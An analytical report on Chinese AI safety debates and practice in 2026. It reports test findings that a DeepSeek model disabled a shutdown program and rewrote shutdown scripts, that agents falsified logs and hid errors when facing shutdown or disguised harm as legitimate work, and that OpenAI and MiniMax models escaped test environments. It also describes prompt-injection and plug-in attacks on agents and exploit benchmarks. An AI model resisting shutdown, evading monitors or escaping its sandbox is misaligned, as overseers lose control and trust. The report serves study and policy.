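A separate test gives the shutdown finding some support. Fangcun AI, another Chinese safety group, had examined DeepSeek's latest model by late October, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). In AsiaOne's version of the story, the model had stronger safety controls than earlier models but could still switch off a program designed to stop it. It could also exploit blind spots in the monitoring and go along with deceptive instructions during long tasks. Because two groups saw the same kind of behaviour within about a month, it is less likely to be the result of a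 quirk in one test.

Concordia tested the model only through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to it. Its testers wrote hostile prompts but did not alter the weights, although Concordia's own framework for open models recommends testing altered versions. The 40 per cent figure applies to the model as DeepSeek trained it, and a modified copy could behave better or worse.

### A tester that also advises developers

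Concordia calls the DeepSeek assessment independent, and the terms of the work give some support to that description. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the findings, which DeepSeek could not revise or veto. The published report includes a result unfavorable to DeepSeek.

But Concordia also sells advice on AI safety and governance, and its work for developers overlaps with its testing. Three of the five people who wrote the DeepSeek assessment, including Brian Tse, also worked with Zhipu on the framework for open-weight models. Both documents appeared in November 2026, and the assessment compares DeepSeek's model with Zhipu's. There is no sign that the overlap helped Zhipu, since DeepSeek's model with guardrails on did as well as or better than the comparable open models on safety.

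DeepSeek published a risk policy about a week after the assessment. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from the framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia thus helped define which risks matter and assessed DeepSeek's model against many of them, and DeepSeek then adopted its categories. Few Chinese organisations have the necessary expertise, so some overlap between these roles is hard to avoid, but a danger missing from Concordia's categories could go unnoticed at every stage. A tester that hopes for further commissions also has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, even when no client can change a particular report.

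Concordia notes that the European AI Office selected it as one of 20 organisations to take part in a 2026 workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The office chose participants partly for their experience in testing models, so the invitation is evidence of competence, but it doesn't show that Concordia is independent of the companies whose models it tests.

A more basic limit is that the platform measures only models that companies have already released, so Concordia can't use it to warn the public about a model that a developer is still training or using only internally. An AI agent could cause trouble on a company's own network months before Concordia can test it. A commissioned assessment could happen earlier, but the developer would have to ask for it and hand over the model.

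## The 2026 debate over AI agents, loss of control and slowing down

In early 2026, many people in China learned about the dangers of AI agents through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on someone's computer. Chinese users nicknamed it "the lobster". By the end of the year, officials, scientists and executives were arguing about whether people could lose control of AI altogether and whether developers should slow down. Some used "control" to mean control over machines, while others meant the state's control over what people do with them.

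### OpenClaw and the lobster manual

An AI agent that misreads a web page can act on the mistake, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would, because it may have permission to open files, send messages and install software. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, issued a more detailed warning. It described prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, for instance by leaking the user's data. CNCERT also listed malicious plug-ins, known software flaws and agents that misunderstand what the user wants, a risk that doesn't require an attacker.

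A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The ministry added its own concern that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation.

According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the phrase "safe lobster farming manual" got more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. The view count doesn't measure how many people read the manual, but few AI safety documents anywhere get that much attention.

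The industry alliance, the AIIA, focused on the cloud companies that host OpenClaw, collecting examples of good practice and running security tests. This focus was sensible because a cloud company can correct a dangerous setting for all its customers at once, while people who install the program themselves have to find the problem on their own. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed the alliance's commitments on agent safety in early February. Security firms published advice on safe installation, and Ant Group worked with Tsinghua University on a framework for protecting the agent at each stage of its use. The newsletter does not mention any cloud company that withdrew OpenClaw or limited what it could do.

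Regulators soon moved from warnings to instructions. CNCERT wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud companies and developers. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, drafted a guide covering steps from choosing a cloud service to uninstalling the program. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said that a well-built agent should be "an honest risk communicator" as well as a capable assistant.

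CAICT's tests of agents on personal devices in the first quarter of 2026 may explain why officials were uneasy. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Chinese developers had spent years filtering the content their models produce, as the law requires, but those filters were of limited use once a model could act.

### From hijacked agents to disobedient ones

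In April TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety. The report sorts the risks by what an agent does (perceive, plan, remember and act) and identifies 11 threats. Most are practical problems such as data leaks, tools used without permission, and one failure setting off others. The report also proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years, starting with a basic security framework.

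The drafters said little directly about loss of control, but AI Safety in China sees some concern about it in two of the recommended measures: limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene in a running system. Both would help whether a criminal has hijacked the agent or it has gone wrong by itself, so engineers can build these protections without first deciding how likely the second case is.

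Meanwhile, a team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile found evidence of the second case. It gave agents tasks that they could complete only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten leading models misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Some falsified logs and hid errors when they appeared to face a shutdown, and others bent rules to help the person they were serving. Models with better reasoning misbehaved no less often, but they broke rules openly and gave an excuse instead of using strategic deception. Every scenario forced a choice between the task and the rules, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary office work, where the two rarely conflict so sharply.

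A Fudan University team found a different pattern in its own test environments. Weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing as legitimate work. If this holds more widely, monitoring that works on today's weaker agents will miss the worst behaviour of stronger ones.

Plug-ins were also a weak point, as CNCERT warned. *SkillJect*, a paper on coding agents, describes an attack that hides malicious code in a plug-in's helper scripts and uses harmless-looking instructions to get the agent to run it. The attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time across four language models, compared with 11 per cent for a crude version.

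### Xi Jinping mentions loss of control

Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026 and gave the opening speech on the 17th. According to the English summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". The summary does not contain the words "loss of control", which Xi used in the Chinese speech. Xinhua's commentary two days later, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), quotes him as saying that measures to prevent loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) must be improved in good time. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

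The speech contained Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank. Xi had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but for future technologies in general. Arcesati was writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, which collected specialists' comments on the speech.

Arcesati doubted that the phrase showed concern about misaligned models. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Party journal *Qiushi* the day before the speech seemed to favour a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. On that view, a society would also lose control if it handed its decisions to perfectly obedient machines.

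She did see some evidence to the contrary in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since "inherent" could refer to flaws in a model's design. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, gave the same words more weight. Chinese leaders used to mention safety last, if at all, she said, and Xi had now put it near the front of a major speech. In her account, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. They also had a diplomatic reason, since a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to engage with what other countries fear. Lu did not claim to know whether the change was sincere or opportunistic.

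The speech alone can't settle the matter, because false answers and biased training data are also "inherent" flaws. Later official documents are better evidence. Two months after the speech, TC260's third governance framework treated loss of control as a technical defect of the models themselves.

Chinese commentators had a concrete case to discuss after two models from the US company OpenAI escaped the isolated environment of a hacking test in mid-July and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for material about the test. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about who takes the blame when AI gets out of control, Zhong Yan (2026) compared the models to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's desk. Zhong argued that an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a path its designers never imagined, so the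 result can be unsafe even if each instruction is safe. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely and Yann LeCun's objection that such fears project human behaviour onto machines, and sided with those who call the risk real.

That is close to how Western safety researchers describe misalignment. Zhong drew a more political conclusion, blaming the incident on America's market-led approach. Zhong argued that refusing to develop AI was no answer, that leading companies should instead proceed prudently, and that every agent should have clear limits on what it may decide.

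Others at the conference were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI itself. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Sixth Tone that many experts feared misuse was developing faster than society's defences (*At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*). Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, read Xi's speech as a sign of tighter regulation and expected more testing before release, although Xi had also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI.

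### Officials answer the American calls to slow down

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk called on companies to slow the development of frontier AI. Amodei also argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security. On Monday, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

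The Chinese wording suggests that Guo was defending China against the charge of being a threat, though foreign commentators generally took his remarks as a rejection of the slowdown or of the danger itself. According to Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), a reporter had asked about American companies that describe China's AI as a threat to the United States, and Guo criticised people who spread "threat narratives" (威胁叙事). He did not address whether an AI system might escape human control. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, notes that Amodei's essay had presented AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes, which made a reply like Guo's almost certain.

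State media developed the argument. Chinese experts told Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Party-owned *Global Times*, that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused both aimed to contain China. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei had combined his appeal with a warning about China, and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because America might lose its edge. But the experts mostly addressed American motives, and bad motives would not make the danger less real.

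When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

### Chen Yixin's six risks and the *Qiushi* essay

The day before Guo spoke, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay in *中国网信*, a journal affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) gives its title, which calls for a security barrier around AI so that the technology can develop in a healthy and orderly way. Few Chinese security officials have written so fully about AI in public. Chen named six kinds of risk, summarised in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

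| Risk | Chen's main concerns |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict. |
| Cyberattacks | Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make attacks faster and cheaper. |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users give sensitive material to foreign services. |
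| Technological imbalance | Certain countries use export controls, trade blacklists and closed systems to hold others back. |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms and poisoned data amplify bias, and nobody can say who is responsible for an automated decision. |
| Warfare | Whoever has the better algorithms for finding and striking targets gains the advantage in battle. |

None of the six categories covers AI escaping human control. The "lobster" appears under spying and leaks, because an outsider might take over the permissions that a user has given the agent. In nearly every entry the danger comes from people, often foreigners. That partly reflects Chen's job, since a counter-intelligence ministry looks for enemies. But one day after the essay came out, another part of the same state described the dangers of AI very differently in TC260's third framework.

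*Qiushi* went much further in its November warning about human survival. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally, listed forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. More alarming, the author wrote, frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion".

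According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers, jacquesthibs adds, take the key term (智能爆发) to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November under a new title, so it was not an editing mistake.

The essay's proposals are far milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wanted better tools for detecting risks, safety red lines, and room for industry to experiment. For international cooperation, Qing Yuan recommended starting with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be the only way to build trust between rivals, but it postpones cooperation on the danger that Qing Yuan ranked highest.

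### Company leaders

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, argued against slowing down. He told reporters in September that American developers had so much computing power that they might see dangers their Chinese counterparts could not. Chinese companies might therefore need to "speed up their pace" until they too could feel the risks, according to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026). Xu added that development and risk management had to be balanced.

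Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab supported his premise. She said people in American labs may see more dangerous things because the work there is faster and closer to the frontier.

Xu's conclusion doesn't follow from this, because a developer can learn from another company's accidents without repeating them, and the Hugging Face break-in was public by then. Chinese models were also already showing some of the warning signs. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found measurable early forms of the abilities and behaviour that could lead to loss of control. Two months after Xu spoke, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model rewrote shutdown scripts. Huawei also sells AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers took Xu's advice.

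Executives at model companies talked more about recursive self-improvement. jacquesthibs reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea" and that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that making such systems safe for the whole world will take international cooperation, but the company isn't waiting for shared safeguards before pursuing them.

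The same observer has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AI that matches people at most work, but not yet in AI far beyond human ability. If so, they would see a model that trains itself as an efficient way to make a better product. The case for a slowdown depends on a further claim, that each improvement speeds up the next until people can't keep up.

### Scientists at the Hong Kong forum

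On 2 December, at a Hong Kong forum co-organised by Tsinghua University, leading Chinese scientists rejected American calls to slow frontier AI research. Amodei had just proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and both he and Altman said their companies had slowed some of their work. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, replied that "development is paramount" and opposed holding back the whole field over individual concerns (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

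Gao made an exception for systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals, which he said should be restricted. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the panellists agreed the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. A strict version of Gao's rule could therefore restrict much of the work that worries Amodei. Gao and Amodei disagree less about which systems are dangerous than about whether to slow everything else for safety.

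The rule works only if a developer recognises such a system in time. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired the discussion, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. His point is the strongest argument made at the forum for a general slowdown, although he did not call for one.

Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. He also wanted companies to be legally required to report incidents, and the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

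Following Gong's analogy with aviation would slow some releases considerably. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and investigators examine every serious crash. No Chinese law requires anything similar for the dangerous abilities of a model whose weights a company publishes.

Chinese scientists may also feel less urgency because they expect powerful AI to arrive later. In a lecture published in March 2026, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua estimated that truly autonomous general intelligence was 15 to 20 years away. But he thought the threat of AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks had already risen from low to medium, and he expected agents to cause unpredictable chains of failures. Someone with these views could want more safety research now but see no reason for a pause.

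### Control against speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) offers a general explanation for these differences. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition. Lee argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, or how fast a model's abilities should grow compared with people's capacity to test and secure it, while the main Chinese debate is about control versus speed. The Chinese leadership worries that the spread of AI could weaken the Party's hold on information, data and social order, but it also wants people and businesses to adopt AI quickly. A government plan aims for use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

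Chen's essay is Lee's best evidence. Chen began with political rumours, including the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, closer supervision of data and domestic technology, and did not suggest slowing down. On this view, security allows faster development. The lobster manual is also consistent with Lee's argument, since the ministry told people how to run the agent safely and did not tell them to stop.

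Lee places the security ministry and the Cyberspace Administration on the side of control, and the economic planning commission and the industry ministry on the side of speed, but admits that the division is imperfect. In the OpenClaw episode, for example, the first warning came from the industry ministry's database, and the alliance that tested the cloud companies works under the same ministry. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, has since said that no single company, industry or country can deal with AI safety alone.

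Many Chinese participants in the debate plainly fear losing control of the AI systems themselves. Scientists such as Andrew Yao had voiced this fear for years, and legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want a future AI law to guard against catastrophes caused by technical loss of control. Lee acknowledges such people but describes them as a small community with far less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries. That was a fair judgement in September, but it needed some revision by late November, by which time the Party's theory journal had twice published a warning about human survival.

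The two kinds of control also support each other up to a point. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argues that officials obsessed with control have little reason to let autonomous machines threaten the Party's hold on power. Both kinds require reliable shutdown mechanisms and agents that stay within their permissions, but they require different tests. A model that hides its abilities from its testers would alarm a safety researcher, even if it satisfied a censor by refusing every forbidden political question.

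Lee's reading on the pace of development is well supported. None of the prominent Chinese officials, executives and scientists who answered the American appeals that autumn supported a general slowdown, not even those who took loss of control seriously. Lee adds that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content than about a future threshold of dangerous ability, because a violation can immediately put their business at risk. A company that restricts a model's hacking skills or delays publishing its weights needs reasons other than complying with those content rules.

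## How Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax limited hacking ability

Between August and December 2026, three Chinese developers each took precautions with a new model because it was so good at hacking. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and MiniMax gave only a few Chinese research institutions access to some of M4's abilities.

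Hacking ability consists of finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the software should prevent, and an exploit is a working attack that uses the mistake. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities as much as attackers do, because a flaw can't be fixed until someone finds it. Building exploits is more useful to attackers, although security teams also do it to show that a flaw is serious. A developer therefore can't limit either skill in a model without also making the model less useful to defenders.

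| | Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | MiniMax, M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Hacking ability grew faster than expected. | Open weights should not push the limits of what AI can do in hacking. | The model broke encryption schemes and could attack the company's own systems. |
| What the company withheld | The weights, for two weeks | Cybersecurity data in training, and with it some of the ability | Some abilities, and the weights for the time being |
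| From whom | Everyone except vetted security partners | All users | Everyone except a few research institutions in China |
| Who checked | Partners that Zhipu had vetted | Moonshot before release, the British AI Security Institute afterwards | MiniMax |

### Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that it was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company would publish the weights two weeks later, after testing the model and strengthening its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the further training of a base model on particular kinds of task. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training.

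GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. It scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack, while GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent, according to the technology site news.baeke.info (2026). On a similar test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours, up from 29. It was still well behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which scored 78.0 per cent on the first test and completed 181 tasks on the second. Zhipu explained that the model improved fastest where it had been furthest behind closed models. That area was building exploits, the more dangerous half of hacking.

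During the two weeks, security partners that Zhipu had vetted evaluated the model. Zhipu then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the two-week wait a temporary guardrail and contrasts it with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

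A delay of this kind gives partners time to look for the worst flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tool, and it gives the developer time to train the model to refuse more requests. But other people can train those refusals away after the release. Zhipu also announced the release date together with the review, which suggests it expected to release the model whatever the partners found. A review protects the public much better if a bad result can stop the release.

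The decision matters more because GLM-5.3 is small enough for far more users to run. It has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### Moonshot removes hacking data from training

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company described the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training and promised to release the weights by 4 November. As Moonshot increased this training, it noticed the model steadily getting better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

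*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot then traced the hacking ability to two sources. One was security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's general and specialised training. The other was a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

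It then measured the effect, which developers rarely do in public. It compared the released model with a version trained on the security material. Each model had up to three attempts, in a controlled environment, to build a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The version with the security material succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model on 81.0 per cent. Even after the cut, K3.1 Pro did better than Kimi K3.

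A simple calculation helps to show how much protection 9.5 percentage points provide. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that attempts don't affect one another. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)³

A score of 90.5 per cent corresponds to a p of about 54 per cent, and a score of 81.0 per cent to about 43 per cent. With a fourth attempt, the released model would reach 89 per cent, close to the other version's 90.5 per cent. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a fourth attempt would probably help less than that, but an attacker can still recover a good part of the ability Moonshot removed by trying again.

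Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under this relative standard, an open model can be as dangerous as closed models were a few months earlier, however dangerous that is, and the permitted level rises whenever OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model. The red lines in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework do not depend on what competitors release.

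K3.1 Pro remained commercially competitive despite the cut, which should make it easier for other developers to follow Moonshot's example. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming, Moonshot reported 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro, 58.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Maier points out that Moonshot assembled these comparisons itself, partly from other companies' published figures, so small differences between the models mean little.

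Studies cited by Tse and colleagues suggest that removing data usually protects an open model better than training it to refuse, but the advantage may be small here. Moonshot found that much of the hacking ability survived the removal. This is probably because writing exploits draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. The ability that was lost came from a limited body of security material, so a well-equipped group could collect similar material and train the model on it. Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released and does not show how well it would perform after such training.

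### The British test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first substantial outside evidence on 8 December. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into by itself from start to finish. These ranges have stronger security measures than AISI's earlier ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first, Doing Life, as a small corporate network with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods switched off.

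K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the Doing Life network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On a harder version of the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but failed. Neither broke into the hardest range, Zero Energy. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into it in tests AISI reported a week earlier.

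Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, so the results support no stronger claim than AISI's that they performed "comparably". With three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and with two, from about 3 to 56 per cent. The networks also had no human defenders who might notice an intruder and respond, so AISI cautioned that the results do not necessarily mean either model could break into a well-defended network.

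The models' scores understate the practical difference between them, because AISI tested them under different conditions. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards to measure the model's full ability, but tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, through an online interface. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any task, and AISI did not need to modify or trick it. Each successful attack cost about $42. Anyone with enough computing power can run K3.1 Pro, whereas Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and blocks dangerous requests, so its ordinary customers don't get the version AISI tested.

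It is surprising that the model never refused, given that its developer had thought about hacking. Refusals offer little protection once the weights are public, but they are useful in a company's own apps and online service, where users cannot retrain the model. Many malicious users would rather use a cheap service than set up a model of nearly three trillion parameters themselves.

AISI's results suggest that Moonshot met its aim of not extending the absolute frontier. GPT-6 Astra, which was already available when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, got further on the hardest range. Moonshot's other assurance, that the model trails closed models that have been public for three months, looks weaker because K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which dates from June. Mythos 5 was also never freely available as Moonshot's weights are. AISI called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level, so Moonshot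 did extend the frontier for models that anyone can download.

AISI tested only the released model, so its results can't show whether removing the data made a difference. An earlier version would be a useful baseline, but the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, had run only selected tests on Kimi K3 in July because of how it was hosted. The report on the website of NIST, the American standards agency, estimates K3's overall hacking ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for the other models.

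The lag between open and closed models is indirect evidence of whether Moonshot's cut slowed the spread of hacking ability. In 2025 the best open models were six to ten months behind closed ones in hacking. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would also match the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro has now matched Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and Moonshot published its weights about five months after Mythos 5 was released. If the cut did slow the spread, the effect was too small to show up in these figures.

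### MiniMax keeps some of M4's abilities in China

MiniMax went further than Moonshot when it presented M4 in early December. MiniMax describes the 2.74-trillion-parameter model as the most intelligent it has trained. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the *Global Times*, M4 broke modern encryption schemes during testing and reinforcement learning. These schemes had passed expert review, and nobody was publicly known to have broken them before. M4 also found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software that companies use in their products. It could combine several flaws to escape its test environment, take control of outside machines and attack MiniMax's own systems.

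MiniMax responded by restricting some abilities in the public version. It will provide those abilities separately to "compliant domestic research institutions". It also delayed releasing the weights (AIAIAI.FYI, *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns*, 2026) and strengthened the security of its own systems.

The company's head of AI safety told the *South China Morning Post* that the model had broken several encryption algorithms submitted to NIST, the US standards agency. NIST runs public competitions in which cryptographers propose new methods and try to break one another's proposals. Many submissions never become standards, so breaking one doesn't mean that criminals can read bank transfers. But the result shows that a model can find weaknesses that human reviewers have missed, and there is no obvious reason this would work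 only on unused algorithms.

*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that a team at Anthropic had also used Claude to break cryptographic algorithms by the summer. On 8 December Anthropic announced that it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, after reports that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had pressed AI companies to curb such research. Anthropic can enforce this with filters on its own servers. MiniMax could not enforce such a block once it published M4's weights, so it has to remove the ability from the model or withhold the weights.

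Accounts differ on which model broke the encryption. The *Global Times* attributes the result to M4, while CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes it to MIM, a separate model that MiniMax uses only internally. Both could be true if MIM is a special version of M4. The difference matters for the eventual release of the weights. If the public M4 never learned to break encryption, people who download it will have to teach it. If MiniMax trained M4 to do it and then suppressed the skill, people who download the model may be able to restore the skill with a little further training, as experiments with other models have shown.

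MiniMax built M4 by training specialist models in 28 fields and then merging them. This method would make the safer option feasible, because a developer could leave one specialist out of the public model and include it in the restricted one.

The published description of the attack on MiniMax's own systems, that M4 "demonstrated the ability", leaves unclear whether engineers told the model to attack them. If they did so as an exercise, the attack shows only how skilled the model is. If M4 did it on its own initiative while working on another task, it was a small case of loss of control, much like the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Restricting what customers can do with M4 would not prevent that kind of incident, since it would happen inside the company before any release. Stronger internal security would help, and MiniMax deserves credit for disclosing an embarrassing weakness.

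Reserving these abilities for institutions in China keeps them from most criminals, but also from many people who could use them for defence. Programmers around the world maintain the open-source software in which M4 found flaws, and cryptographers in many countries work on the algorithms submitted to NIST. Foreign governments will also wonder whether some of the chosen institutions work for the Chinese state. They have little ground to object to such restrictions in principle, because in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos.

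### The argument over open weights and defence

Moonshot repeated the familiar Chinese argument that open models help defenders, especially with old systems that get little attention. It added that hacking ability should spread gradually.

Zhipu has the best evidence that a capable model finds flaws that people miss. Working with Chinese security teams, it used GLM-5.3 to identify 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Experts reviewed the findings, and 1,097 of the vulnerabilities were of medium or high severity. The flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average, and the oldest dated from 1981. Few organisations pay people to review code that old, so a model that does it cheaply gives most of them a check they lacked.

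But Zhipu and its partners did this work before the company published the weights. The work therefore shows that a capable model helps defenders, which hardly anyone disputes, but it doesn't show that they need to be able to download it. Anthropic or OpenAI could offer the same service to registered security teams and turn attackers away.

There are two good reasons why such a service can't replace open weights. Many banks, ministries and manufacturers don't want to send their source code to a foreign company, and with open weights they can run the model on their own machines. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open models. Access to a closed model can also disappear for political reasons, as it did for foreign users of Mythos in June. A security team in Brazil or Indonesia wouldn't lose access to a model it had downloaded.

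Critics reply that attackers get the same tool on the same day and can use it faster. Three days after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with hacking skills at or near the highest level. OpenAI had an interest in warning about open models because it sells access to closed ones, and Zhipu and Moonshot have an interest in defending open models because their businesses depend on them.

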